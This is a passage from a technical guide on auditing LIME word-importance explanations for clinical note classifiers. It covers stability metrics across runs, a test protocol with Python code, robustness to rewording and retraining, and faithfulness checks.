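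Overlap and Jaccard give the same information when both lists have k words, since the Jaccard index equals o/(2 − o) for an overlap of o. Both ignore the order of words within the lists. Both also depend on the length of the note, because two random lists of k words from a note with d distinct words share k/d of their words on average. For an incident report with 12 distinct words and k = 10, the average overlap is 0.83, so even meaningless weights would appear to agree well.

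Spearman and Kendall use the order, but in the table they leave out "admit" and "dyspnea", the words on which the runs disagree. A common alternative is to place a missing word just below the list, in sixth place here. Spearman then falls to 0.71 and Kendall to 0.47, so a report has to state which convention it used. Another weakness, which Burger and colleagues point out, is that swapping the first two words of a list lowers either correlation by the same amount as swapping the last two.

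The auditor can also avoid missing words by ranking every word in the note. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, do the equivalent for LIME explanations of scanned pages, where the features are regions of the image. For R runs, they average the Spearman correlation ρ over all pairs of runs a and b:

consistency = (2 / (R(R − 1))) · Σ ρ(a, b)

In a long note, the unimportant words dominate the Spearman correlation between runs. If two runs put the same ten words at the top in the same order but rank the other 390 at random, their correlation is only about 0.07, although the printed top-ten lists are identical.

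Rank-biased overlap compares the lists at every depth and gives the top ranks more weight. Let A_d be the share of the first d words that the two lists have in common:

| Depth d | Shared words | A_d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

The extrapolated version assumes that the agreement at depth k continues further down:

RBO = A_k · pᵏ + ((1 − p)/p) · Σ A_d · pᵈ

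The sum runs from d = 1 to k. The setting p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more of the weight on the first few ranks. At p = 0.8, the first term is 0.80 × 0.328 = 0.262 and the second is 0.25 × 1.721 = 0.430, which add up to 0.69.

Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap because it accounts for position and can compare lists that differ in length or share no words. They compared a list of 50 features with 50,000 random shuffles of it. Jaccard and the rank correlations, applied to the top five, gave zero for more than half of the shuffles, while rank-biased overlap still distinguished between them.

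Its main drawback is that the score depends heavily on p. The same two lists score 0.47 at p = 0.5 and 0.75 at p = 0.9. Burger and colleagues used p = 0.75 for film reviews and p = 0.32 for their shortest texts. The measure can also penalise a meaningless difference. For the toy classifier that looks for "chest pain", the two words have the same limiting weight, so their order is random. Swapping them at the top of otherwise identical lists lowers the score from 1 to 0.80.

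### Comparing the weights

Two runs can list the same word and disagree about what it does. If "no" has a weight of +0.02 in the first run and −0.02 in the second, every measure in the table counts it as a match. Sign agreement catches this:

sign agreement = shared words with the same sign in both runs / shared words

If one of four shared words changes sign and the other three keep theirs, the sign agreement score is 3/4, or 0.75. The score ignores the size of the weights, so a word whose weight falls from 0.30 to 0.01 still counts as full agreement.

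The spread of a word's weight is its standard deviation over R runs:

sⱼ = √( Σ (βⱼᵣ − β̄ⱼ)² / (R − 1) )

Here βⱼᵣ is the weight of word j in run r, and β̄ⱼ is its average over the runs. The surrogate has to include every word. The spread is in the same units as the weights, so the auditor can compare it directly with a weight or with the gap between two words. Whether the list would change also depends on those gaps. A spread of 0.01 is enough to reorder words that are 0.002 apart but is harmless for a word that leads by 0.10. The estimate of the spread is also rough, with an error of about 24% from 10 runs and 16% from 20.

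Visani, Bagli and colleagues cover both kinds of comparison with two indices, each scored from 0 to 100. The variables stability index (VSI) is the top-k overlap averaged over all pairs of runs, so it is 80 for the two lists above. It misses the same differences between runs that overlap misses.

The coefficients stability index (CSI) compares the words' weights across runs. For each word, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the weight in every run that selected the word. It then finds the share of pairs of intervals that overlap, and averages these shares over the words. Visani, Bagli and colleagues use intervals because the ridge penalty biases the weights by an amount that depends on the draw, so the usual test for equal coefficients can't be used.

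CSI can be high even when the weights are imprecise. If two independent runs estimate the same weight and their intervals are correct, the intervals overlap 99.4% of the time, however wide they are. LIME's kernel weights make the formula's intervals slightly too narrow. For a long note at the default kernel width, the standard-error approximation used earlier gives an overlap rate of about 98%, which hardly changes between 5,000 and 500,000 perturbed notes. CSI also cannot assess a word that only one run selected, such as "admit" or "dyspnea", because there is no second interval to compare.

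The two indices were designed for tabular data models. Visani, Bagli and colleagues demonstrated them on a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans, with 10 runs and the top seven of 20 variables. A poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty made the explanation unstable, and the indices detected the instability. The researchers expect the indices to work for text as long as the surrogate is a ridge regression, the default in the LIME package. In OptiLIME, Visani and colleagues measured stability with the same two indices.

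### How well runs have agreed in practice

Burger and colleagues reran LIME on unchanged text and measured how many of the top words stayed in the list. They used this as the baseline for their experiments with reworded text.

| Dataset | k | n | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 4,500 | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 2,500 | 88% | 85% | 76% |
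| Gender-bias texts | 2 | 1,500 | 89% | 87% | 93% |

For film reviews, a second run replaced nearly one in five of the top words. The order changed more, with an average Spearman correlation between 0.48 and 0.66, counting negative values as zero. The table's rows are hard to compare because k and n differ. The classifier also affected stability, but not consistently. RoBERTa had the least stable explanations for symptom descriptions and the most stable for the gender-bias texts.

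LIME runs on posts about depression agreed about as well as those on film reviews. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* reports five runs per post, each with 5,000 to 10,000 perturbed copies. For the top ten words, the average Jaccard index (labelled "Overlap@K" in the paper but defined in a footnote) was 0.66 when the classifier predicted emotions and 0.68 when it predicted severity. The Kendall correlations were 0.56 and 0.58. A Jaccard index of 0.66 means that two lists of ten share about eight words.

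The study had set targets of at least 0.60 for this measure and 0.50 for Kendall. For rare emotions such as suicidal intent, the top-ten scores were 0.61 and 0.51, just above the targets. The 95% confidence intervals for these scores reach down to 0.56 and 0.45, so the true averages could be below the targets. The scores are also averages over posts, and the study's examples include individual posts with unstable rankings.

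Posts of this kind average between 100 and 230 words. Repeated runs are likely to agree less on longer inputs. Some evidence comes from event logs, which record the steps of a process in order, such as a patient's hospital care or the handling of a traffic fine. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) ran LIME with 10 seeds on 10 cases from each of 22 datasets. They applied VSI to the smallest set of top-ranked events that could reproduce the prediction, so the number of events was not fixed in advance.

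For a neural network, LIME's VSI, on a scale from 0 to 1, tended to be lower in datasets with longer sequences (Spearman −0.66). It was between 0.28 and 0.56 in four datasets with average lengths of 77 to 152 events. For a classifier based on decision trees, the correlation with length was much weaker (−0.16). The neural network's scores also varied by prediction task, with 0.54, 0.63 and 0.96 for three tasks based on the same log of sepsis cases. An auditor therefore can't assume that a stability result for one classifier will hold for another, even on the same patients.

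Telnoff and colleagues found the same effect of size within a single kind of input. They divided scanned pages into text boxes and a grid, and varied how fine the grid was. The average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.84 with a 4 by 4 grid and 0.62 with a 30 by 10 grid. Agreement rose with the number of perturbed images, but more slowly when there were more regions. None of these experiments used long clinical notes, so an auditor of discharge summaries has to measure stability directly.

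### Separating the weights of two words

Average agreement doesn't show which part of a ranking is reliable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, address this by comparing how the weights of two features are distributed over many runs. They estimate a smooth curve for each feature's weights, p(x) and q(x), and define the distance between the curves as

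distance = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) dx / ∫ max(p, q) dx

The distance is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they don't overlap at all. An explanation is k-stable if every pair among its top k features is at least a chosen distance apart. Conti and colleagues set this minimum distance at 0.9.

If both weights follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, a distance of 0.9 means their averages are about 2.7s apart. A single run would then put the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time. For a long note at LIME's default settings, with a surrogate error of 0.15, s is about 0.006, so a distance of 0.9 requires a gap of about 0.016. Extra runs make the estimates of the curves more accurate but don't make the curves narrower, because they describe the weights a single run at a given n would produce.

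Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset. When they repeated the analysis with fewer runs, LIME's results changed little. But with only five runs, the distances were somewhat too large on one dataset, so using so few can make a ranking look more reliable than it is.

Conti and colleagues also tested whether the top features, in any order, stood apart from the rest. On data about customers leaving a company, about 60% of LIME's explanations passed with six features, but only about 30% with four. A longer list can therefore be more reproducible than a shorter one if the shorter list's cutoff falls between features with similar weights. All four datasets were tabular, and the researchers leave text for future work. A discharge summary has far more features than these tables and many more near ties.

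### A test protocol

The following test uses the simpler measures and reports the result for each word.

1. Choose the notes before looking at any explanations. One option is 45 notes, five from each combination of three ranges of length and three ranges of predicted probability. The probability matters because a prediction that stays near 1 whatever LIME removes gives small weights, and their ranking may be mostly chance.

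2. Check that the classifier gives the same output for the same text.

3. Fix k and all the settings. The test has to use the same n as the audit. If the audit will report averages of four runs, each result in the test must also be an average of four runs.

4. Explain each note 10 to 20 times with different seeds, and record the seeds.

5. For each word, record in how many runs it reached the top k, how often its weight was positive, and the average and spread of its weight.

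6. Report the average overlap for all the notes and show the least stable notes in full.

The main calculations are short:

```python
from collections import Counter
from itertools import combinations
import numpy as np

k, runs = 10, []
for seed in range(101, 121):
    explainer = LimeTextExplainer(
        feature_selection="none", random_state=seed)
    result = explainer.explain_instance(
        note, classifier, num_samples=5000)
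    runs.append(dict(result.as_map()[1]))

tops = [set(sorted(r, key=lambda j: -abs(r[j]))[:k])
        for r in runs]
recurrence = Counter(j for top in tops for j in top)
overlap = np.mean([len(a & b) / k
                   for a, b in combinations(tops, 2)])
weights = np.array([[r[j] for j in sorted(r)] for r in runs])
spread = weights.std(axis=0, ddof=1)
```

Here `recurrence` counts the runs in which each word reached the top k. The words appear as index numbers, which stay the same across runs on a given note.

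Running LIME 20 times on each of 45 notes, with 5,000 perturbed versions per run, requires 4.5 million queries, or about 34 hours at 27 ms per query. Starting with 10 runs per note halves the time, and the auditor can then add 10 more for the notes where the result is unclear.

The recurrence in a small number of runs is only an estimate of the true recurrence, the share of all possible runs in which the word would reach the top k. If a word has a true recurrence of q, it appears in all 20 runs with probability q²⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 0.86. A word present in 20 of 20 runs therefore has a true recurrence above about 86%, with 95% confidence. The same reasoning gives these lower limits:

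| Runs in which the word appears | True recurrence is above |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% |
| 15 of 20 | 54% |

Each limit applies to one word at a time. If ten words each appear in all 20 runs, the auditor can be 95% confident only that all ten have true recurrence rates above about 77%. To show with the same confidence that a single word recurs more than 95% of the time, the auditor would need 59 runs, with the word appearing in every one.

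An auditor learns more from how often each word recurs than from the average overlap. An overlap of 0.80 between lists of ten could mean that the same eight words always appear and the other two vary by chance. It could also mean that the ten places are drawn from 12 or 13 words, each missing from one run in five. The auditor can report eight words with confidence in the first case, but no word is certain to appear in the second.

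Averages over notes can mislead in the same way. If 40 of the 45 notes have an overlap of 0.96 and the other five have 0.40, the average is about 0.90. The five unstable notes may share a feature, such as great length or a particular template, which the auditor can see only if the report lists those notes.

### What to do when a note fails

The simplest remedy is to raise n. The spread in the test runs shows in advance by how much.

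The average of 20 test runs of 5,000 perturbed notes each is about as precise as one run with 100,000, so the auditor has usually done much of the computation for a more precise list already. The spread of the averaged weights is about 22% of the spread of single-run weights. Because the averaged list's stability differs from that of the single runs, it needs its own test. One way is to split the 20 runs into two groups of ten, average each group and compare the two lists. Their weights will differ by about 1.4 times as much as those of two averages of 20 runs.

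If the words at the end of the list keep changing, the auditor can shorten the list to the words that recur. This takes no extra computation and is often the only solution for near ties, which no practical n will separate. The auditor should state in the report that the list is shorter because the omitted words were unstable.

Using larger features may also make runs agree more closely. In the experiments by Telnoff and colleagues, dividing the page into 16 plain blocks gave an average correlation of 0.98 between runs. An auditor could treat each sentence or section of a note as one feature. This would show only which part of the note mattered, but a reproducible result for the "Social history" section is more useful than a list of ten words that changes with the seed.

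Repeated runs will still disagree on some notes. The prediction may depend slightly on hundreds of words, or hardly change whatever LIME removes. The auditor should report these notes as unexplained and include them in the totals, for example by writing "LIME gave no reproducible word list for 6 of 45 notes." Leaving them out would make the method look more reliable than it was.

When runs disagree, choosing the seed with the most sensible word list hides the instability and favors what the auditor expected to find. Widening the kernel or raising the ridge penalty until the runs agree also hides it. Both settings change the values the weights converge to, so the stable explanation may differ from the one the auditor set out to estimate.

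### Why there is no accepted pass mark

Published thresholds are conventions. The depression study set its targets of 0.60 and 0.50 in advance but did not derive them from anything. Conti and colleagues say no threshold is best for every purpose and suggest stricter ones for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis. Visani, Bagli and colleagues recommend high VSI and CSI values but do not say how high.

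A common pass mark would be hard to define. The two lists that begin with "pain" and "chest" would pass a threshold of 0.75 on overlap but fail it on Jaccard. A fixed threshold on either measure would also be much easier to meet for a 12-word incident report than for a 400-word discharge summary. Agreement also rises with n, so a pass might mainly show that the auditor ran more queries.

Better agreement between runs does not always mean a better explanation. Conti and colleagues note that a method that returned the same wrong weights every time would get the highest possible agreement score. In the study of scanned pages, the 16 plain blocks gave the most consistent explanations, but regions based on text boxes better identified what affected the classifier's output.

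It is more useful to choose the requirement before running the test, based on the claim the audit will make. For example, the auditor could require every word named in the conclusions to appear in at least 18 of 20 runs, with the same sign each time. To claim that one word matters more than another, the auditor would also need the first to have the larger weight in nearly every run. If the claim is only that the classifier uses a template header, it is enough for the header to recur, even if the other nine words on the list change every time.

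## Whether the explanation survives rewording or retraining

An explanation is robust if it stays much the same when someone rewords the note slightly or retrains the classifier. Repeated runs don't test this, because they use the same note and the same classifier. In a hospital, different doctors may write "dyspnea", "breathlessness" or "SOB" for the same symptom, and the hospital may retrain its classifier as new records come in.

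An explanation can be perfectly stable across seeds and still not be robust. Suppose an invented note reads "Dyspnea and ankle swelling. Takes furosemide." Furosemide is a drug that removes excess fluid. A toy classifier for heart failure returns 0.8 if the note contains "dyspnea" or "furosemide", and 0.2 otherwise. It doesn't recognise "breathlessness". If all combinations of kept and removed words count equally, the weights are:

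| Word | Note with "dyspnea" | Note with "breathlessness" |
|---|---|---|
| The symptom word | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| furosemide | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Every other word | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Changing one word in the note removes the symptom from the explanation and doubles the weight of the drug, although the classifier returns 0.8 for both versions. This happens even with enough perturbed notes that every seed gives the same weights for a given version.

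### Word substitutions in symptom descriptions

Burger and colleagues tested how much small changes of wording can alter LIME's explanations. Their classifiers sorted the symptom descriptions into 21 diagnoses. They replaced a few words in each description with close substitutes, looking for the replacements that changed the explanation most without changing the predicted diagnosis. They did not allow the top three words to be replaced.

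The table gives the share of the top three words that stayed in the top three. The first column of results is the repeated-run baseline from the previous section.

| Classifier | Second run, same text | Random substitutions | Substitutions chosen for their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| BERT | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| RoBERTa | 76% | 77% | 67% |

On average across the three classifiers, the chosen substitutions lowered the share of top words kept from 83% to 71%, or about one extra top word lost for every three descriptions. The top words also moved further in the ranking than they did in a repeated run, about twice as far for RoBERTa and three times as far for the other two.

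In one example, the patient describes a skin rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers, an odd diagnosis for those symptoms. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in the explanation's word ranking, a much larger shift than average. The predicted diagnosis did not change.

Random substitutions made little difference beyond the baseline, and this result is more relevant to ordinary variation between clinicians. The substitutions chosen to produce the largest change are closer to a worst case, but may overstate it. Each comparison includes LIME's sampling noise, and a search for the largest change tends to pick comparisons in which that noise was large. For example, the lowest of 20 normally distributed scores is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. Explaining the final pair of texts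 again with new seeds would remove this bias.

### How much depends on the measure

The same group later questioned how researchers measure this kind of instability. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) repeated the search with nine similarity measures. They counted an explanation as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold of 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. Depending on the measure and threshold, the share of explanations that changed ranged from 0% to 100%.

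One reason is that most measures treat a synonym as a completely different word. In one of their examples, "vomit" had a weight of 0.35 and ranked third. After the patient's "vomit" became "puked", the new word also ranked third, with a weight of 0.34. A strict measure counts this as one word lost and another gained. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, recalculated the scores with partial credit for synonyms. These are the results for symptom descriptions at the 50% threshold:

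| Measure | Explanations counted as changed | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall distance | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

Burger (2025) reports in *Quantifying True Robustness* that, averaged over the four thresholds, the correction reduced the rate from 64% to 8% for Jaccard and from 67% to 2% for Spearman's footrule, which adds up how far each word moves. For rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5, the rate fell only from 18% to 17%.

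The Kendall result has a different cause. Unlike the Kendall correlation described earlier, the Kendall formula in these papers counts the positions at which two lists have different words. If one new word enters at the top and pushes the rest down by one place, every position differs and the similarity is zero. Burger and colleagues attribute the rate of nearly 100% to LIME's own run-to-run variation and say the edits contributed little. The same pair of explanations can also look similar on one measure and different on another, as in the "vomit" example, which scored 0.75 on rank-biased overlap and 0.10 on Kendall.

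The synonym correction is weakened by its reliance on word embeddings, which represent words as points in space and place words used in similar contexts close together, even when they are not synonyms. When Burger used a thesaurus instead, the corrected Jaccard rate was 28% rather than 8%. The correction also does not account for the 2023 result for the top three words, because the experiment did not allow those words to be replaced.

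The results also depend on the search method. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) compared the original search with a broader one on about twenty symptom descriptions. Using rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5 and a threshold of 30%, the original search succeeded on 9% of the descriptions and the broader one on 45%. Using the Jaccard index and a threshold of 40%, the original search succeeded on 65% and the broader one on 50%. If a search finds no damaging substitution, a better search might still find one.

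Some of the substitutions also changed the meaning. In a description of a scaly rash on the back, elbows and knees, the original search replaced "knees" with "hips". Knees are a typical site for psoriasis, so it is reasonable for a classifier to treat the two words differently, and perhaps the explanation should change too.

For an audit, it is safer to have clinicians write a few alternative wordings and confirm that they mean the same thing. The auditor can then use the same measure to score repeated runs and reworded notes, and report the two scores together. Long notes need a separate test, since the later experiments left out even film reviews. Testing those reviews would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

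### Is the explainer or the classifier responsible?

When swapping in a synonym changes LIME's word list, the explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may really treat the two words differently. In the furosemide example, the classifier does treat them differently, so LIME is correct. The changed word list reveals a weakness that can't be seen from the identical predictions, which is that a breathless patient who does not take furosemide would get a score of 0.2.

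Real classifiers can also be sensitive to synonyms. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports that classifiers of biomedical papers became less accurate as more words were replaced with synonyms or related concepts. The differences between training methods were small when 30% of the eligible words were replaced, and clearer at 50% and 100%.

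In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) found evidence that training affects the robustness of explanations. They reworded biomedical texts, including hospital discharge summaries averaging 2,500 words, and compared explanations before and after. They did not use LIME, and most of their methods calculate how the output responds to small input changes without random sampling, so sampling noise cannot explain the changes in those methods' explanations. For the discharge summaries, the cosine similarity between the two explanations was 0.70 for one method and between 0.00 and 0.35 for the other three.

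For abstracts about cancer, adding reworded texts to the classifier's training data raised the similarity of one method's explanations from 0.06 to 0.46, and training the classifier to keep its explanations steady raised it to 0.65. The explanation method was the same throughout, so at least part of the instability came from the classifier. Training on reworded texts helped much less for discharge summaries.

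Burger and colleagues do not determine how much the classifier contributed to the changes they found. They kept the predicted diagnosis fixed but allowed its probability to shift, which could legitimately change LIME's weights.

To find out for a particular note, the auditor can delete one word at a time from each version and compare the classifier's outputs:

| Text sent to the toy classifier | "Dyspnea" version | "Breathlessness" version |
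|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Without the symptom word | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Without "furosemide" | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Deleting "furosemide" has no effect in one version and lowers the probability by 0.6 in the other. The classifier therefore depends on the word differently in the two versions, and no adjustment to LIME should make the explanations agree. Deleting only the symptom word would have missed this difference, so the auditor needs to test the deletion of every word that ranks highly in either list.

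Even if the single deletions agree, the cause is still uncertain. For example, if the note also contained "cardiomyopathy" and the classifier treated it as a third sign of heart failure, no single deletion would change the output in either version. LIME's weights would still differ, because some perturbed notes lack two of the three words.

A second check removes most of the sampling noise by using the same pattern of removals for both versions. In the LIME package, the removals depend only on the seed and the number of features. If the versions differ by one word and have the same number of features in the same order, the same seed removes the corresponding words from each. With all words in the surrogate, the difference in weights is then

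β_B − β_A = H · (f_B − f_A)

Here f_A and f_B are the lists of classifier outputs for the two sets of perturbed notes, and H is a matrix that depends only on the removals and LIME's settings. If the classifier returns the same output for both notes in every matching pair, the weights are identical. In the code below, `weights` is the `run` function from the earlier pilot runs, with the note as its first argument and n set to 5,000.

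```python
shift = np.array([
    weights(note_b, s) - weights(note_a, s)
    for s in range(1, 11)])
mean_shift = shift.mean(axis=0)
error = shift.std(axis=0, ddof=1) / np.sqrt(10)
```

By the earlier standard-error rule, the difference between two independent runs with σ = 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.009. Matching the word removals across the two runs reduces this to about 0.001 if the surrogate's typical error on the differences in output is 0.03. Replacing "short of breath" with "dyspnea" changes the number of words, so the auditor would need a custom splitter that treats the phrase as a single feature before matching the removals.

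The two checks together narrow down the cause:

| Weights with matched removals | Single-word deletions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The original lists differed because of sampling noise |
| Differ | Differ | The classifier uses the words differently |
| Differ | Agree | The difference appears only when several words are missing |
| Agree | Differ | LIME's averaging hides a difference near the full note |

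In the third case, the auditor can delete pairs of words or use a narrower kernel. If the difference appears only in copies missing a third of their words, it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles real notes.

### Retraining the classifier

Training a transformer involves random choices, such as the order of the training texts and the starting weights of the final layer. Two training runs on the same data can therefore produce classifiers that are equally accurate but rely on different words.

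In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained 200 classifiers to separate news from opinion in French press articles, changing only the random seed. They selected 100 with accuracies between 95.0% and 95.7% and explained their predictions on two short texts with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network. LRP gives the same result every time for a given classifier and text. The correlation between explanations from different classifiers was only 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. For another article, two classifiers relied mainly on punctuation and conjunctions, while a third gave more weight to political actors such as "gouvernement".

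A logistic regression trained on 19 features of the text gave identical explanations each time it was retrained on the same data, though new training data could still change them. Its accuracy was only 88.9%.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied what affects how sensitive explanations are to the training seed. For each task they again trained 200 classifiers, kept a subset with similar accuracy, and applied LRP to texts that every classifier in the subset classified the same way. Their stability score is the average correlation between each classifier's explanation and the mean explanation of the others.

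Word order had the smallest effect on stability. In a set of 10,000 ten-word sentences, one class always contained "John" and the other always contained "James". Stability on these sentences was almost perfect, and shuffling the words lowered it slightly.

The class had a larger effect. When random words replaced "James", only the absence of "John" identified the second class. An explanation can't highlight a missing word, and stability for that class fell to about 0.7. Many clinical classes, such as "no complication", are also identified by what is absent, so their word lists may change more with retraining than those for a named disease.

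The task had the largest effect on stability. Explanations were more stable for astrophysics and mathematics abstracts, which the classifiers separated with 99.8% accuracy, than for news and opinion articles, which they separated with about 96% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the abstracts' distinctive vocabulary made the difference, but the two tasks also differed in language, average length (148 and 339 tokens) and underlying model, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Clinical tasks that depend on the whole course of treatment, such as predicting length of stay, are probably more like classifying news and opinion articles.

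Larger features may also make explanations more stable across retraining. *More Than Words* (2021) found that explanations based on sentences usually agreed better across retrained classifiers than those based on words, although the exceptions included a RoBERTa classifier on a medical dataset. In one comparison, the top quarter of sentences was identical in 53% of cases.

The LRP studies do not show how much LIME's lists would change, but averaging more LIME runs cannot remove any differences between the classifiers themselves. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) points out that two users could see different words ranked as important for the same input, even when their models make identical predictions.

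An audit applies to one trained version of a classifier, so its record should identify the exact model file, tokenizer and text preprocessing steps. The findings may not hold for a retrained version, even if its accuracy is the same. The auditor should rerun LIME on the same notes with the same seeds, so that both versions receive the same perturbed notes, and check any large change in the explanations by deleting single words.

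To find out whether its training procedure tends to produce a certain fault, the hospital can train several classifiers, say five, with different seeds and audit each one. If a template header ranks highly in all five, that suggests a problem with the data or the procedure. If it ranks highly in only one, choosing another version may avoid the fault, but the next retraining could bring it back.

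## Whether the highlighted words drive the prediction

An explanation is faithful if the words it lists affect the classifier's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should distinguish faithfulness from other desirable properties of an explanation and treat it as a matter of degree, not pass or fail.

A list of top words can be stable across runs and still be unfaithful to the classifier. Suppose a toy classifier for one-sided conditions returns 0.8 if a note contains exactly one of the words "left" and "right", and 0.2 if it contains both or neither. A long note that contains each word once gets 0.2, and deleting either word raises the probability by 0.6. With the default settings and a very large number of perturbed notes, LIME gives each word a weight of only −0.16 with every seed. Comparing runs would not reveal this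 problem, but checking the surrogate's fit would, because its R² is only about 0.17.

### Simple classifiers that LIME explains correctly

The best evidence for LIME comes from classifiers simple enough that we already know which words drive the prediction. For a classifier that only checks for one word, as in the earlier sepsis example, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's limiting weights are 1 for that word and 0 for all the others, at any kernel width.

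They also covered classifiers that need several words at once, which are the building blocks of decision trees. In a long note with a very wide kernel, their formula gives each of p required words a weight of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)):

| Words the classifier needs together | Weight of each | Effect of deleting one from the full note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1 |
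| 4 | 0.2 | −1 |

The required words still stand out because all the others get weights near zero. But the required words' weights shrink as p grows, even though the prediction still depends on every one of them.

LIME's limiting weights for the sum of two classifiers are the sums of its weights for each classifier, so its explanation of a random forest is the average of its explanations of the trees.

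For linear models, Mardaoui and Garreau assumed TF-IDF input, which gives a word a high score if it is frequent in the note and rare in other notes. A linear model multiplies each score by a coefficient and adds up the results. LIME's weight for word j is then approximately

βⱼ ≈ 1.36 · λⱼ · φⱼ

where λⱼ is the coefficient and φⱼ is the word's TF-IDF score in the full note. If "sepsis" has a coefficient of 2 and a score of 0.15, it contributes 0.30 to the output and gets a weight of about 0.41. The factor is the same for every word, so the ranking is right. It is larger than 1 because the software rescales the TF-IDF scores of each text to a fixed length, which means that removing some words raises the scores of the rest.

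Mardaoui and Garreau derived the factor of 1.36 for a very wide kernel and were surprised that it also matched runs at the default width. The match is partly luck, because they approximated an average in the derivation. Without that approximation, the factor for a long text is 1.6 for a very wide kernel and 1.3 at the default width.

A clinical example seems to contradict these results. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, trained a logistic regression to predict death in hospital from admission notes. Such a model gives the true contribution of each word directly. In the one note they show, LIME's list shared only "intubated" and "unrespons" (short for "unresponsive") with the true list, while SHAP's list differed from the true list by one word.

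This example covers only one note. They ran LIME through a library that offers only the tabular version, so they probably explained a table of word scores instead of removing words from the text. The tabular version samples differently, and Mardaoui and Garreau's results don't apply to it. Logistic regression also uses a nonlinear function to turn the linear score into a probability, which Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for linear models leaves out. The example is a good reason to test a new LIME set-up on a model with known weights before using it on a transformer.

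### Why the guarantees don't cover transformers

Mardaoui and Garreau's convergence theorem applies to any classifier with a bounded output, including a transformer, so LIME's weights will converge to fixed values. But nobody has shown that those values reflect how the transformer uses the words.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that the transformers it analyses cannot be additive, apart from trivial ones whose output is constant or depends only on the first word. An additive model gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. If "perfect" has a positive weight, a text made up of that word five times must score higher than a text made up of it once. A transformer's attention takes a weighted average over the words, and the average of five identical items is the same as one of them, so the transformer returns the same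 output for both texts.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the signals that tell a transformer each word's position. Leemann and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers, which include these signals, on artificial texts whose labels followed a sum of word weights. When they gave the trained models only the word "perfect", repeated different numbers of times, the outputs hardly changed.

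The proof concerns all possible texts, though, and LIME only needs to approximate the model well on copies of one note with words removed. It can also rank the words correctly even if their weights are the wrong size. Leemann and colleagues tested several methods by deleting words from film reviews in the order each method ranked them, with lower scores being better. LIME scored 0.024 on BERT, about as well as any other method. On GPT-2 it scored 0.230, compared with 0.042 for SHAP. An auditor can't assume that LIME will work equally well on two transformers, even for the same task.

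Lopardo and colleagues warn that the approximation errors in their one-layer formula could build up in a transformer with several layers.

### What a sum of word weights leaves out

In the invented note "Denies chest pain. Had chest pain last week. Takes aspirin.", "Denies" had an in-context weight of −0.11, although deleting it alone changes nothing. Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions:

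| Question | Answer for "Denies" |
|---|---|
| How much does its presence change the probability, averaged over the cut copies? | −0.11 |
| How much does it change the probability of this note, with every other word in place? | 0 |
| How much does it change the probability of a note that contains only "Denies chest pain"? | −0.6 |

An audit report that gives only the weight leaves readers to guess which question it answers. Many will assume it is the second.

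The word's effect depends on what else the note contains, which is called an interaction. For two words a and b, the auditor can measure it with four queries:

interaction = f(full note) − f(without a) − f(without b) + f(without both)

The interaction between "Denies" and the second "chest" is 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6. It would be exactly zero in any sum of word weights, so the surrogate cannot show it.

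A note with 400 distinct words has 79,800 pairs, too many to check routinely. The top ten words have only 45 pairs, and checking them takes 56 queries, including the full note and the ten single deletions. The top words are also worth pairing with any nearby negations, since a word like "denies" may not reach the top ten.

### Reading the surrogate's R²

The LIME package stores the weighted R² in the explanation's `score` attribute. With f̄ as the weighted average of the classifier's outputs, it is

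R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

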